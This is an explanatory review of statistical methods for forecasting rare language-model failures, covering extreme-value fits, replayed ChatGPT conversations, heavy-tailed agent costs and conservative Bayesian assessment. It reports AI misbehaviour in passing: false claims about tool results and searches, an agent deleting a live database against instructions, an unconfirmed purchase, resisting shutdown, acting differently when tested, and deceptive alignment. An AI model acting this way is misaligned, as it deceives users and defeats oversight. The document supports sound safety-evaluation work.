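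Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, look inside the model for signs of an approaching failure. They have it write many answers to one query at once, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activity. They copy answers from thinly populated groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if they replace an unfinished answer of weight 1/100 with four copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/400. The estimate is right on average however they form the groups, but poor groups make it less precise, and a single run can then miss the failure entirely.

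### Known inputs and recognizable failures

All of these methods require a reliable way to recognize failures. Kim and colleagues had a formula for every answer, and Eshra and colleagues could count tokens. Angell and colleagues used other language models as judges, whose mistakes can outnumber the real failures when those are very rare. Importance sampling can't correct for these mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge reports a failure, rightly or wrongly.

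The evaluator also has to specify the distribution of inputs, and the estimated rate applies only to that distribution. If the mix of inputs later changes, the evaluator can sometimes use the existing results to calculate a new rate without another test. In the dosing example, suppose one question in ten concerns kidney disease instead of one in 1,000. The model would then fail on kidney disease questions in 0.2 percent of all questions, provided the new patients resemble those in the original questions.

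Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give every possible input at least a tiny probability. This could help detect whether a model would ever do something catastrophic, but the estimate would not give the failure rate in normal use. The rate would also be very hard to measure, because the situations that matter might make up a very small share of the distribution.

Reweighting cannot supply results for a situation that the distribution leaves out. Kim and colleagues' estimates for the juggling problem cover 31 fractions but not 3/11, so the model's failure rate on 3/11 could be zero or as high as its rate on 2/7.

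## How failures are forecast from a small trial to full use

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes the model likely to help with something it should refuse. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred. Importance sampling can estimate a fixed small probability, but a developer also needs to know how bad the worst cases will get as use grows. Forecasts of those worst cases extend a pattern from a small trial to much wider use, so they are reliable only if the pattern continues.

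### Using near misses

A test that samples one answer per query records only whether that answer was a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that any one answer shows the behavior being tested for. A thousand queries might all get safe answers even though one of them had a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer and most had less than one in a billion. The highest of these probabilities show how close the model came to failing.

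The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1 percent and 0.4 for 50 percent. It rises without limit as the probability approaches 100 percent, so a line through the scores can never forecast a probability above 100 percent.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which each additional unit of score makes queries rarer by about the same factor. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above s is then a straight line:

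ln(share above s) ≈ a × s + b

The slope a is negative because high scores are rare. To find a and b, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They want to know Q, the score that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n queries. Setting the share to 1/n gives

ln(1/n) = aQ + b

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b)/a

The last line of the paper's derivation has ln n − b instead of ln n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct formula.

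Suppose that the slope is −6 and that the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01 percent. Its score is −2.22, which makes b about −20.2. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.5, so Q is about −1.45. Converted back to a probability, this forecasts that the worst of the 100,000 queries will have about a 1.4 percent chance of producing the behavior, up from 0.01 percent in the test. With the misprinted sign, the same numbers would give 99.5 percent.

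The forecast depends heavily on the slope, which comes from only ten points. A slope of −5 would give 2.6 percent in this example, and a slope of −8 would give 0.6 percent. The range widens as the number of queries grows. For 10 million queries, the same slopes give about 23 and 5 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers divided these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for real use. For two Claude models and their base models, they compared forecasts from the small sets with the elicitation probabilities they measured in the larger ones.

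For comparison, they made log-normal forecasts, which fit a bell curve to all of the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| What the researchers forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
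| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63 percent chance of getting at least one.

The line did better than the bell curve in every row, which suggests that the highest scores contain information about rare failures that the rest do not. But the average error of 1.7 for forecasts of the highest probability amounts to a factor of about 50. Of these forecasts, 72 percent came within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of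 ten.

Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, because a developer who relies on one may release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the line errs on the side of caution.

Most of these tests used the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate from the model's token probabilities. But a model could convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, although the probabilities were also much larger than in the other tests. Angell and colleagues combined importance-sampling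 estimates, which take less computation, with extreme value theory to forecast average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test.

The method also worked for behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.06 powers of ten. It rose to 0.19 in the cases that matter most, where no set of instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it would do in a real task.

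### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute some of the forecast error to chance, because the ten highest scores vary from one test to the next. The usual way of fitting the line also makes forecasts somewhat too high on average, because it assumes that about one query in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores, when often fewer do. This bias is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts underestimated risk only a third of the time.

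The true tail may also curve. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. In both cases, the top ten scores of a small test often still appear to follow a straight line.

A more serious error occurs when the test misses a kind of query entirely. Suppose one query in 10,000 is in a rare language, and the model gives harmful answers to half of these queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast for 100,000 queries might be 1.4 percent, as in the earlier example. But the larger set would contain about ten rare-language queries, each with a 50 percent chance of a harmful answer. A better formula would not help, because the model's behavior on ordinary queries may not be evidence of how it behaves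 in the rare language.

Forecasts based on real prompts can also have large errors. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case with a small Qwen model, it was about 60 times too low, even though the larger set had only eight times as many prompts as the test. They picked that case to illustrate a large error, but the fact that the forecasts were too low for every model is more worrying than any single error. Jones and colleagues generated their queries about each substance by giving the same instructions to the same model, so those queries were probably much more alike than real users' prompts.

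Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During extra training, they repeatedly split many inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They fit the line to the small set, measure its error on the large one, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce that error. If an adjustment would make the forecast more accurate by raising a risk score, they block it.

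In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and the researchers arranged the inputs so that a small test would usually miss the riskiest kind. The extra training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, making the error itself nearly eight times smaller. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly for low risk did. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version that changed the model less cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. The method needs a training set that includes the rare kind of input, so there is little reason to expect it to help with situations nobody has collected examples of.

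### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer that already runs a popular chatbot has a large sample of what users ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used such a sample to forecast the behavior of new models. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

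The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, it tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and false claims to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files.

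Replaying ordinary conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognize. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, it labeled as tests at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional evaluations, but only about 5 percent of real ones and a similar share of replayed ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore be less likely to distort this forecast.

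Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts from replayed conversations with forecasts from a set of difficult prompts that had previously made OpenAI's models misbehave. Both methods predicted whether each kind of banned content would become more or less common with the next model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations gave the right direction 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Neither model had failed on any of those prompts, so comparing the models gave no direction.

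The 92 percent figure covers few cases, and a developer can't know before release which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 cases, forecasts from the replayed conversations were right in 20 and those from the difficult prompts in 16.

A simpler forecast was harder to beat. It assumed that each kind of misbehavior would be exactly as common with the new model as with the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations did better than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average over all of them (p = 0.66 in a test of whether they were more accurate). They did better in 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The table gives four of the categories, in bad replies per 100,000:

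| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts the model had reason to think were made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast caught a threefold rise in false claims about tools, which the previous rate could not have revealed. But it predicted that made-up facts would become half as common, and they became more common instead.

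A model is calculator hacking when it uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate of this behavior was 21 times too low, while an estimate that kept the old rate would have been about three times too low. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulation were perfect, the rates would match those in real use. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the test setup and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

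The researchers had to change the setup after GPT-5.4's release, so the forecasts for that model were not made entirely in advance, but they finalized them before looking at the results. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

### New kinds of misbehavior

A list of 20 categories can't cover misbehavior nobody has thought of, so Williams and colleagues also had an automated system search the conversations for new kinds. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which that behavior first appeared. A search of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new.

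They calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior could be and still escape this search. They assumed that the search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the chance of missing any of them at 5 percent, they could allow at most a 0.5 percent chance of missing each one. A behavior expected to appear 20 times in the sample has about that chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Twenty in 700,000 is about 0.003 percent, so the search supports the claim that no new kind of misbehavior was more common than that.

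At that rate, a billion replies would still include almost 30,000 examples. The claim also depends on the search detecting everything that appears ten times, and the main evidence for this is that it found one fairly common behavior in retrospect. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method soon runs out of data for rarer failures.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change things outside the conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent. The simulator received a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions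 from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, this happened only 11.6 percent of the time.

### When a few failures do most of the damage

A forecast of how often a model fails counts every failure equally. Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argue in *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* that total harm can grow while misbehavior becomes rarer. Developers mostly test for and train away common failures that do little harm, while severe incidents may continue or get worse.

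Researchers estimated the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 of Apollo's own coding sessions. The costliest 10 percent of sessions accounted for 57 percent of the total, and the costliest 1 percent (about 254 sessions) for 20 percent. An exponential curve, in which each additional dollar of cost makes sessions rarer by the same factor, fits these data poorly. It would put only about 33 percent of the total in the costliest 10 percent of sessions and about 6 percent in the costliest 1 percent.

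Two other curves fit much better. In a Pareto distribution, each doubling of x divides the share of sessions that cost more than x dollars by the same factor. A Pareto distribution with a cutoff behaves similarly up to some cost, above which the share falls much faster. Scheurer and colleagues extrapolated both curves to 10,000 times as many sessions, or about 254 million. The most expensive session would typically cost about $10,000 with the cutoff and about $760,000 without it.

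Researchers can't tell from the observed sessions which curve is right, because the curves differ mainly at costs that few or none of the sessions reached. Suppose that above some high cost, the curve without the cutoff predicts three sessions in the sample and the curve with it predicts one. If the researchers find two, the data hardly favor either curve, since the chance of finding exactly two is about 22 percent under the first and 18 percent under the second. At still higher costs, both curves predict that a sample of this size will probably contain no sessions, so finding none is little evidence for either. Many more sessions would help, but researchers would have to wait for the expensive mistakes to happen.

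Knowing what an agent can spend and access could sometimes settle how costly its mistakes can be when the data can't. If an agent can spend at most $5,000 and has no access to anything else of value, its mistakes can't cost $760,000. But if it can delete a company's customer records, the cutoff may lie far above any cost in the sample, or there may be no useful cutoff.

The shape of the curve matters to insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that incidents seem to be getting rarer per unit of use, while the largest losses are growing. It contrasts a 2022 case, in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, with a 2025 lawsuit against Google over false claims its AI search feature made about a solar company, which lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Two cases involving different kinds of product are weak evidence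 of a trend, but the paper's warning about insurance still holds if the tail is heavy enough. Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling many policies, because good luck on some offsets bad luck on others. If a single loss can exceed all the premiums combined, each new policy adds more risk of ruin than money to cover it.

### When future use differs from the trial

All these forecasts assume that future use will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their larger sets from the same source. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts are conditional on the conversations they sampled, and the curves fitted to Apollo's sessions apply to more sessions of the same kind. A distribution shift can therefore make a forecast wrong even if the mathematics is right and the sample is large.

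In the earlier example with a slope of −6, the forecast worst elicitation probability was 0.01 percent among 1,000 queries and 1.4 percent among 100,000. If the riskiest kinds of query become 100 times as common, users need to send only about 1,000 queries to reach 1.4 percent. People trying to misuse a model can cause such a shift deliberately. Once someone posts a working prompt online, a query that used to arrive once in 100,000 may arrive every few minutes.

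Ordinary use changes as well. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehavior varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from product updates rather than users. They also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to test whether outside researchers could make such forecasts without OpenAI's private data. Because those conversations were old, the results also show roughly how much an outdated sample affects the forecasts. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations, and were right about the direction of change only 64 percent of the time.

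A 2.4-fold error is modest when the conversations are two or three years old, so forecasts of fairly common misbehavior seem to stay useful through gradual change. This is weaker evidence about rare situations, because an average over familiar categories can stay accurate while a new kind of use goes badly. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. When a developer first lets a chatbot make payments, for example, old conversations contain no payments to replay, and the losses from past mistakes include none from payments sent to the wrong person.

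Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the queries that users send. A developer could refit the line every day and restrict the model if the forecast risk rose too high. This would catch a gradual shift early, but a new and dangerous kind of query can affect the forecast only after someone has sent it.

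## Whether the amount of training data can replace direct evidence

Every forecast of a model's failures starts from observations of how that model, or an earlier one, behaved. For many rare situations nobody has such observations, but the developer still knows how many tokens the model trained on. If a large enough token count could justify confidence by itself, nobody would need to test the model in those situations. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), regulators and developers increasingly treat thresholds for related quantities, such as computation, capability or safety scores, as proxies for acceptable safety, although these thresholds are often incomplete or depend on the context.

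### Arguments from past success

Scaling laws have predicted the average loss of models of very different sizes, so a developer who trains on ten times as much text can reasonably expect a better model. But a rare situation contributes almost nothing to that average.

Developers could fit a separate scaling law to rare text, for example by measuring how well a series of models predicts case reports about one uncommon disease. That curve would concern the right subject, but the evidence would come from collecting the reports and running the models on them, not from the volume of training data. The curve would also have to predict both loss and wrong answers, and task performance often doesn't follow a scaling law.

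Large models have also handled many tasks that nobody tested in advance. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) takes some comfort from how well current systems behave on unfamiliar inputs. Carlsmith compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would but may still be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike their training data. Similarly, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites models that learned to follow instructions in a narrow domain, such as answering questions in English, as evidence that the skill carries over widely.

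However, these successes are not a sample of the situation in question. People remember and publicize the surprising ones, and they do the same with failures. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, list a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither the successes nor the failures show how often models succeed in unfamiliar situations.

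Even an imperfect sample provides some evidence, though. If a model handled 95 of 100 unfamiliar situations well, and a new one seems no different from the rest, it is reasonable to guess that the model has a 95 percent chance of handling the new one well. That could be enough for suggesting recipes, but a hospital would want much more confidence before letting a model set doses.

People also trust each other to handle emergencies they have never rehearsed. Passengers trust a pilot who has never flown through volcanic ash, partly because the pilot has studied and practiced so much else. If broad experience justifies that trust, it might seem to justify trusting a model trained on more text than any pilot has read.

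But the passengers have other reasons for their trust. They are human like the pilot, so they can roughly predict how the pilot will react to fear or to an absurd instrument reading. Airlines also have decades of records of what trained pilots do when something unexpected happens. A language model's behavior is harder to predict. The model that answered 12 when it needed 2/7 of 84 could usually calculate fractions, and few people with that skill would make the same mistake. Carlsmith accepts that if a system's motivations are unlike human ones, people will find it harder to predict how those motivations apply in a given case.

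Language models can also have long records. A popular chatbot answers more questions in a day than a doctor does in a lifetime, and its record applies to every copy because the copies are all the same model, whereas every new pilot is a different person. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also found Claude's answers to tricky ethical dilemmas remarkably similar to those of a trustworthy person. But a record that consists mostly of ordinary questions is mainly evidence about ordinary questions, and it may not apply to the next version of the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that manufacturers freeze aircraft software once it has been certified, while developers keep retraining AI systems and giving them new tools.

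The size of the training set can still provide some evidence of reliability, and probability theory offers a way to calculate how many tests that evidence could replace.

### How many tests a good starting point saves

Suppose that a model either never fails in a certain situation or fails there 1 percent of the time. A flawless model passes every test, while the other model passes each one with a probability of 0.99. Each test without a failure therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the flawless model by 1/0.99, and after n of them

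odds after the tests = odds before the tests × (1/0.99)^n

Being 99.9 percent confident that the model never fails means having odds of 999 to 1. An evaluator who starts from even odds needs

n = ln 999 / (−ln 0.99)

which is about 690 tests without a failure. If the training data justified starting at 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, the tests would only have to multiply the odds by 111, and about 470 would be enough. Every tenfold increase in the starting odds saves about 230 tests. The training data could replace the tests entirely only if they justified starting at 99.9 percent, which is the confidence that the tests were supposed to provide.

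The example leaves out other failure rates. A model that fails once in 1,000 queries has about an even chance of passing all 690 tests. If it passed, the evaluator would be 99.9 percent sure that it never fails, and would be wrong. By the rule of three, the tests alone would exclude only failure rates above about 0.4 percent. The rest of the evaluator's confidence came from assuming that there were just two possibilities.

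### Using only the beliefs that evidence supports

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, can avoid this mistake by using conservative Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain and extend this method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, then updates those probabilities with the results. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can justify, such as a 90 percent probability that the software has no faults. The assessor then considers every set of starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favorable result.

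In the earlier example, suppose that the assessor has a justified probability that the model never fails in a situation, but has no idea what its failure rate would be otherwise. The assessor wants to show that the chance of any failure in the next 1,000 queries about the situation is at most 0.1 percent. A high failure rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and an extremely low one would be unlikely to cause a failure in the next 1,000 queries. The least favorable rate is therefore in between, and it falls as the number of tests grows.

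| Starting confidence that the model never fails | Tests needed if the only other possibility is a 1% failure rate | Tests needed if the failure rate could otherwise be anything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 690 | about 278,000 |
| 90% | about 470 | about 39,000 |
| 99% | about 230 | about 3,200 |
| 99.9% | none | none |

An evaluator who started with 90 percent confidence and stopped after 470 tests would have to accept a chance of failure of up to about 4 percent over the next 1,000 queries, about 40 times the target. Raising the starting confidence from 50 to 90 percent reduces the number of tests needed by about 239,000 under the conservative method, compared with 220 under the less conservative one. This reduction is a fair argument for counting training data as evidence, but 39,000 tests would still be needed.

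A single failure during the tests reduces the guaranteed chance of answering the next 1,000 queries without failing to zero, however many successes follow. The failure proves that the model isn't flawless, and the assessor has said nothing about how often an imperfect model fails, so the least favorable possibility is that it fails almost every time. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, which may seem too strict, on the grounds that the assessor has offered no evidence against very high failure rates. To get a guarantee above zero after a failure, the assessor needs a justified belief that the failure rate is probably low even if it isn't zero.

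Salako and Muhammad also compare the conservative method with a common starting assumption, that all failure rates from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely. Under that assumption, software has to handle 4,602 queries without a failure to support about 99 percent confidence that it will handle the next 46. They then keep only the total probability the assumption gives to each of three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, from one in a million to one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With only those totals, the software has to handle 46,861 queries without a failure. In the least favorable case, nearly all the probability is on a failure rate of about one in 4,200, which is slightly too high for the claim but low enough that the software could pass thousands of tests. If one query fails, the required number rises to 9,229 under the full assumption and 52,320 under the reduced one.

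These calculations assume that test results are independent of one another. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can have a large effect. Tests of a language model are often not independent, since many prompts may be versions of the same few cases.

### What could justify a high starting confidence

For ordinary software, assessors draw on successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process. Training data would fit best in the last category, so conservative Bayesian inference does not exclude them, but it is hard to decide what number they support.

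*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, finds that assessors can reach useful conservative conclusions from limited prior knowledge. But according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), evidence other than road tests would have to support very strong beliefs to make up for too little driving. As part of the solution, the paper proposes separate safety systems that don't rely on machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods and so justify more confidence in them than in the main system.

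The best way to turn an amount of training data into a starting probability that a model is reliable would be to check how well training data has predicted reliability before. Suppose a developer has tested a model in 20 rare situations, each with about the same amount of relevant training text, and found it apparently flawless in 18. It would then be reasonable to start with a probability of roughly 90 percent that the model is flawless in another situation chosen in the same way. To justify starting at 99.9 percent by the rule of three, the model would have to be apparently flawless in all of about 3,000 such situations. At 690 tests each, that would take about 2 million tests, and the conservative method would require many more.

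Such a record could still be worth collecting, because the developer could use it for many untested situations. But its value would come from the tests. Without them, a developer who says that 30 trillion tokens justify a starting confidence of 90 percent has no more support for that figure than for 60 percent.

There is also a limit to how much confidence evidence from other conditions can add. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's record in one setting should count in another. In its example, the assessor starts out 80 percent confident in the car and 90 percent confident that the new setting is no harder than the old one, since dangerous scenarios make up 9 percent of driving there instead of 14 percent. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the car is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios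 from the old setting raises it to about 89.9 percent, where it levels off. This limit depends on the initial assumptions, so more driving in the old setting could not remove it. Training text is even less direct evidence, because it contains no record of the model's behavior.

### Why no method covers every kind of case

Some statistical guarantees of average performance hold whatever distribution the data come from, so a developer can use them without settling on starting beliefs. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) examined whether such guarantees could also hold for each kind of case.

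Their example is a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 units. A statistician can produce such ranges by fitting a prediction formula to half of the clinic's records and measuring its errors on the other half. The statistician then finds a margin that covers 95 percent of those errors, with a small correction for sample size, and adds it on both sides of each new prediction. If new patients come from the same population as the records, on average at least 95 percent of the ranges will contain the patient's actual drop. This holds for any population and any formula, although a poor formula gives wide ranges.

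The guarantee applies to the average over all patients. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else. A doctor would prefer a guarantee that holds for each patient, given that patient's age, history and symptoms. Earlier work had proved that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the population. When patients' characteristics vary continuously, a method with this guarantee would have to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average for almost every patient, because no finite number of records can rule out the possibility that patients with one exact combination of characteristics respond completely differently.

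Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, that the ranges are right at least 95 percent of the time in every group that makes up at least a certain share of patients. If that share is 10 percent, the statistician can meet the guarantee simply by making the ranges right 99.5 percent of the time overall. Even if all the errors fall in one group of that size, they affect only 5 percent of its cases. But this makes the ranges much wider, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

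For a group that makes up one patient in 10,000, the overall rate would have to be 99.9995 percent. The statistician would need about 200,000 records in the second half of the data to reach that rate. With fewer, the margin would be infinite. The theorem concerns ranges for numerical outcomes, so it doesn't apply directly to a chatbot's answers, but the same arithmetic limits what a language model's overall failure rate shows about a rare situation.

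The result leaves an assessor two options. The first is to name the groups in advance, such as patients of similar age with similar symptoms, and collect enough cases from each. Barber and colleagues describe a method for this. For a language model, it would mean testing the situation directly.

The assessor can also make assumptions, such as that similar patients have similar outcomes. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) surveys later research that accepts either weaker guarantees or extra assumptions. The assumption that similar inputs have similar results often fails for language models, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests. A developer who relies on it therefore has to show that it holds for the model and situation in question.

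### Substitutes for testing the situation itself

One substitute for direct evidence is a tested relationship between the amount of relevant training text and the conditional failure rate. Kandpal and colleagues' curve is an early example, but it covered accuracies far too low to count as reliable, and many of the documents they counted did not contain the answer. A developer would need to count relevant documents more accurately, measure failure rates in many rare situations, and check the predictions on other situations not used to fit the relationship. The developer would also need to recheck the relationship for each new model, because training runs on the same data can produce models with different weaknesses.

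Reliability tests have to use data that is independent of the training data. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that evaluators can't detect a bias in the training data if their tests depend on the same data. For example, if medical texts rarely describe a disease in children, a developer who draws test cases from those texts may test few such cases and conclude that the model answers questions about the disease reliably.

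Formal proof can replace testing when someone can state the required property exactly, because a proof covers every input, including those that nobody has thought of. But a property like "gives good medical advice" is hard to define exactly. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) also argues that the statistical basis of language models can't support the firm assurances that safety engineering requires. It cites the engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the usual process in which engineers check each part of a system against a precise specification.

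That objection is weaker if engineers prove something about the software around the model. A short program could block any dose above a fixed maximum listed in a table, and engineers could prove that it does so whatever the model outputs. The proof would establish that the system never recommends more than the correct maximum, provided that the table is right and the prescription has to pass through the program. The dose could still be wrong for the patient, who may need a tenth of the maximum.

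A developer can also restrict a model to tested situations. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. Rabanser and colleagues note that a less capable system can be highly reliable within such limits. A hospital might allow a model to answer questions about 50 common drugs and send all other questions to a pharmacist. This works only if the hospital can reliably tell which questions fall inside the limits, and if the tests reflect the variety of those questions. Unusual situations can still arise within the limits, such as when a patient with a very rare disease asks about a common drug.

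*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer releases a system in stages and gradually loosens the limits on its use. Safe operation at one stage supports a somewhat bolder claim at the next. Early use carries little risk because it is limited. But a stage with few examples of a rare situation adds almost no evidence about that situation. The method also requires someone to notice any failures.

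A model that abstains on unfamiliar inputs doesn't need a list of approved situations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) counts an agent as behaving safely if it declines a task it can't complete or passes it to a person. Suppose a filter recognizes 99 percent of questions about an unusual drug interaction and sends them to a pharmacist. If the model would get half of all such questions wrong, the filter lowers the system's failure rate in that situation from 50 to 0.5 percent. But showing with 95 percent confidence that the filter misses at most 1 percent of these questions takes about 300 examples without a miss, and someone who has those examples could also use them to test the model.

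The filter could avoid this problem if evidence showed that it recognizes unfamiliar inputs of all kinds, including kinds its designers left out. It would still miss failures on inputs that look ordinary. A filter that rejects too many inputs also makes the model less useful, and there may be nobody available to answer the questions it rejects.

A more ambitious method estimates the failure rate without finding an input that causes a failure. Wu and Hilton did this by extrapolating from a model's internal activity. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes the approach partly as a defense against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals. Testing might never reveal such a model, because the model could recognize the tests. So far, researchers have tried such methods only on small models and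 harmless events, and nobody has shown that they work for complex failures in large models.

### Rare misbehavior in mostly aligned models

Researchers disagree about how much of the existential risk (x-risk) from AI comes from rare situations. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. On November 19, 2026, Rohan Subramani published *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, a discussion among people who work on AI safety. A model is aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend.

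Subramani put forward three claims:

1. Today's AI systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs they meet in practice.
2. This will remain true up to and including early superintelligences.
3. Even if it always remains true, the existential risk from misalignment is above 10 percent, because of what the systems do on the tiny minority of other inputs.

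Subramani thought the first claim was about 90 percent likely to be true, and the second about 80 percent likely if the first is true. That makes the chance that both are true about 72 percent. Subramani also believed the third claim, with a 20 percent chance of changing their mind within six months.

Scale is one reason to take the third claim seriously. If AI systems take 10 billion actions a day and one in a billion is dangerously misaligned, that makes ten a day. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so a single unusual event could affect many of them at once. Scheurer and colleagues estimated the cost of agents' mistakes and found that a few failures can do most of the damage.

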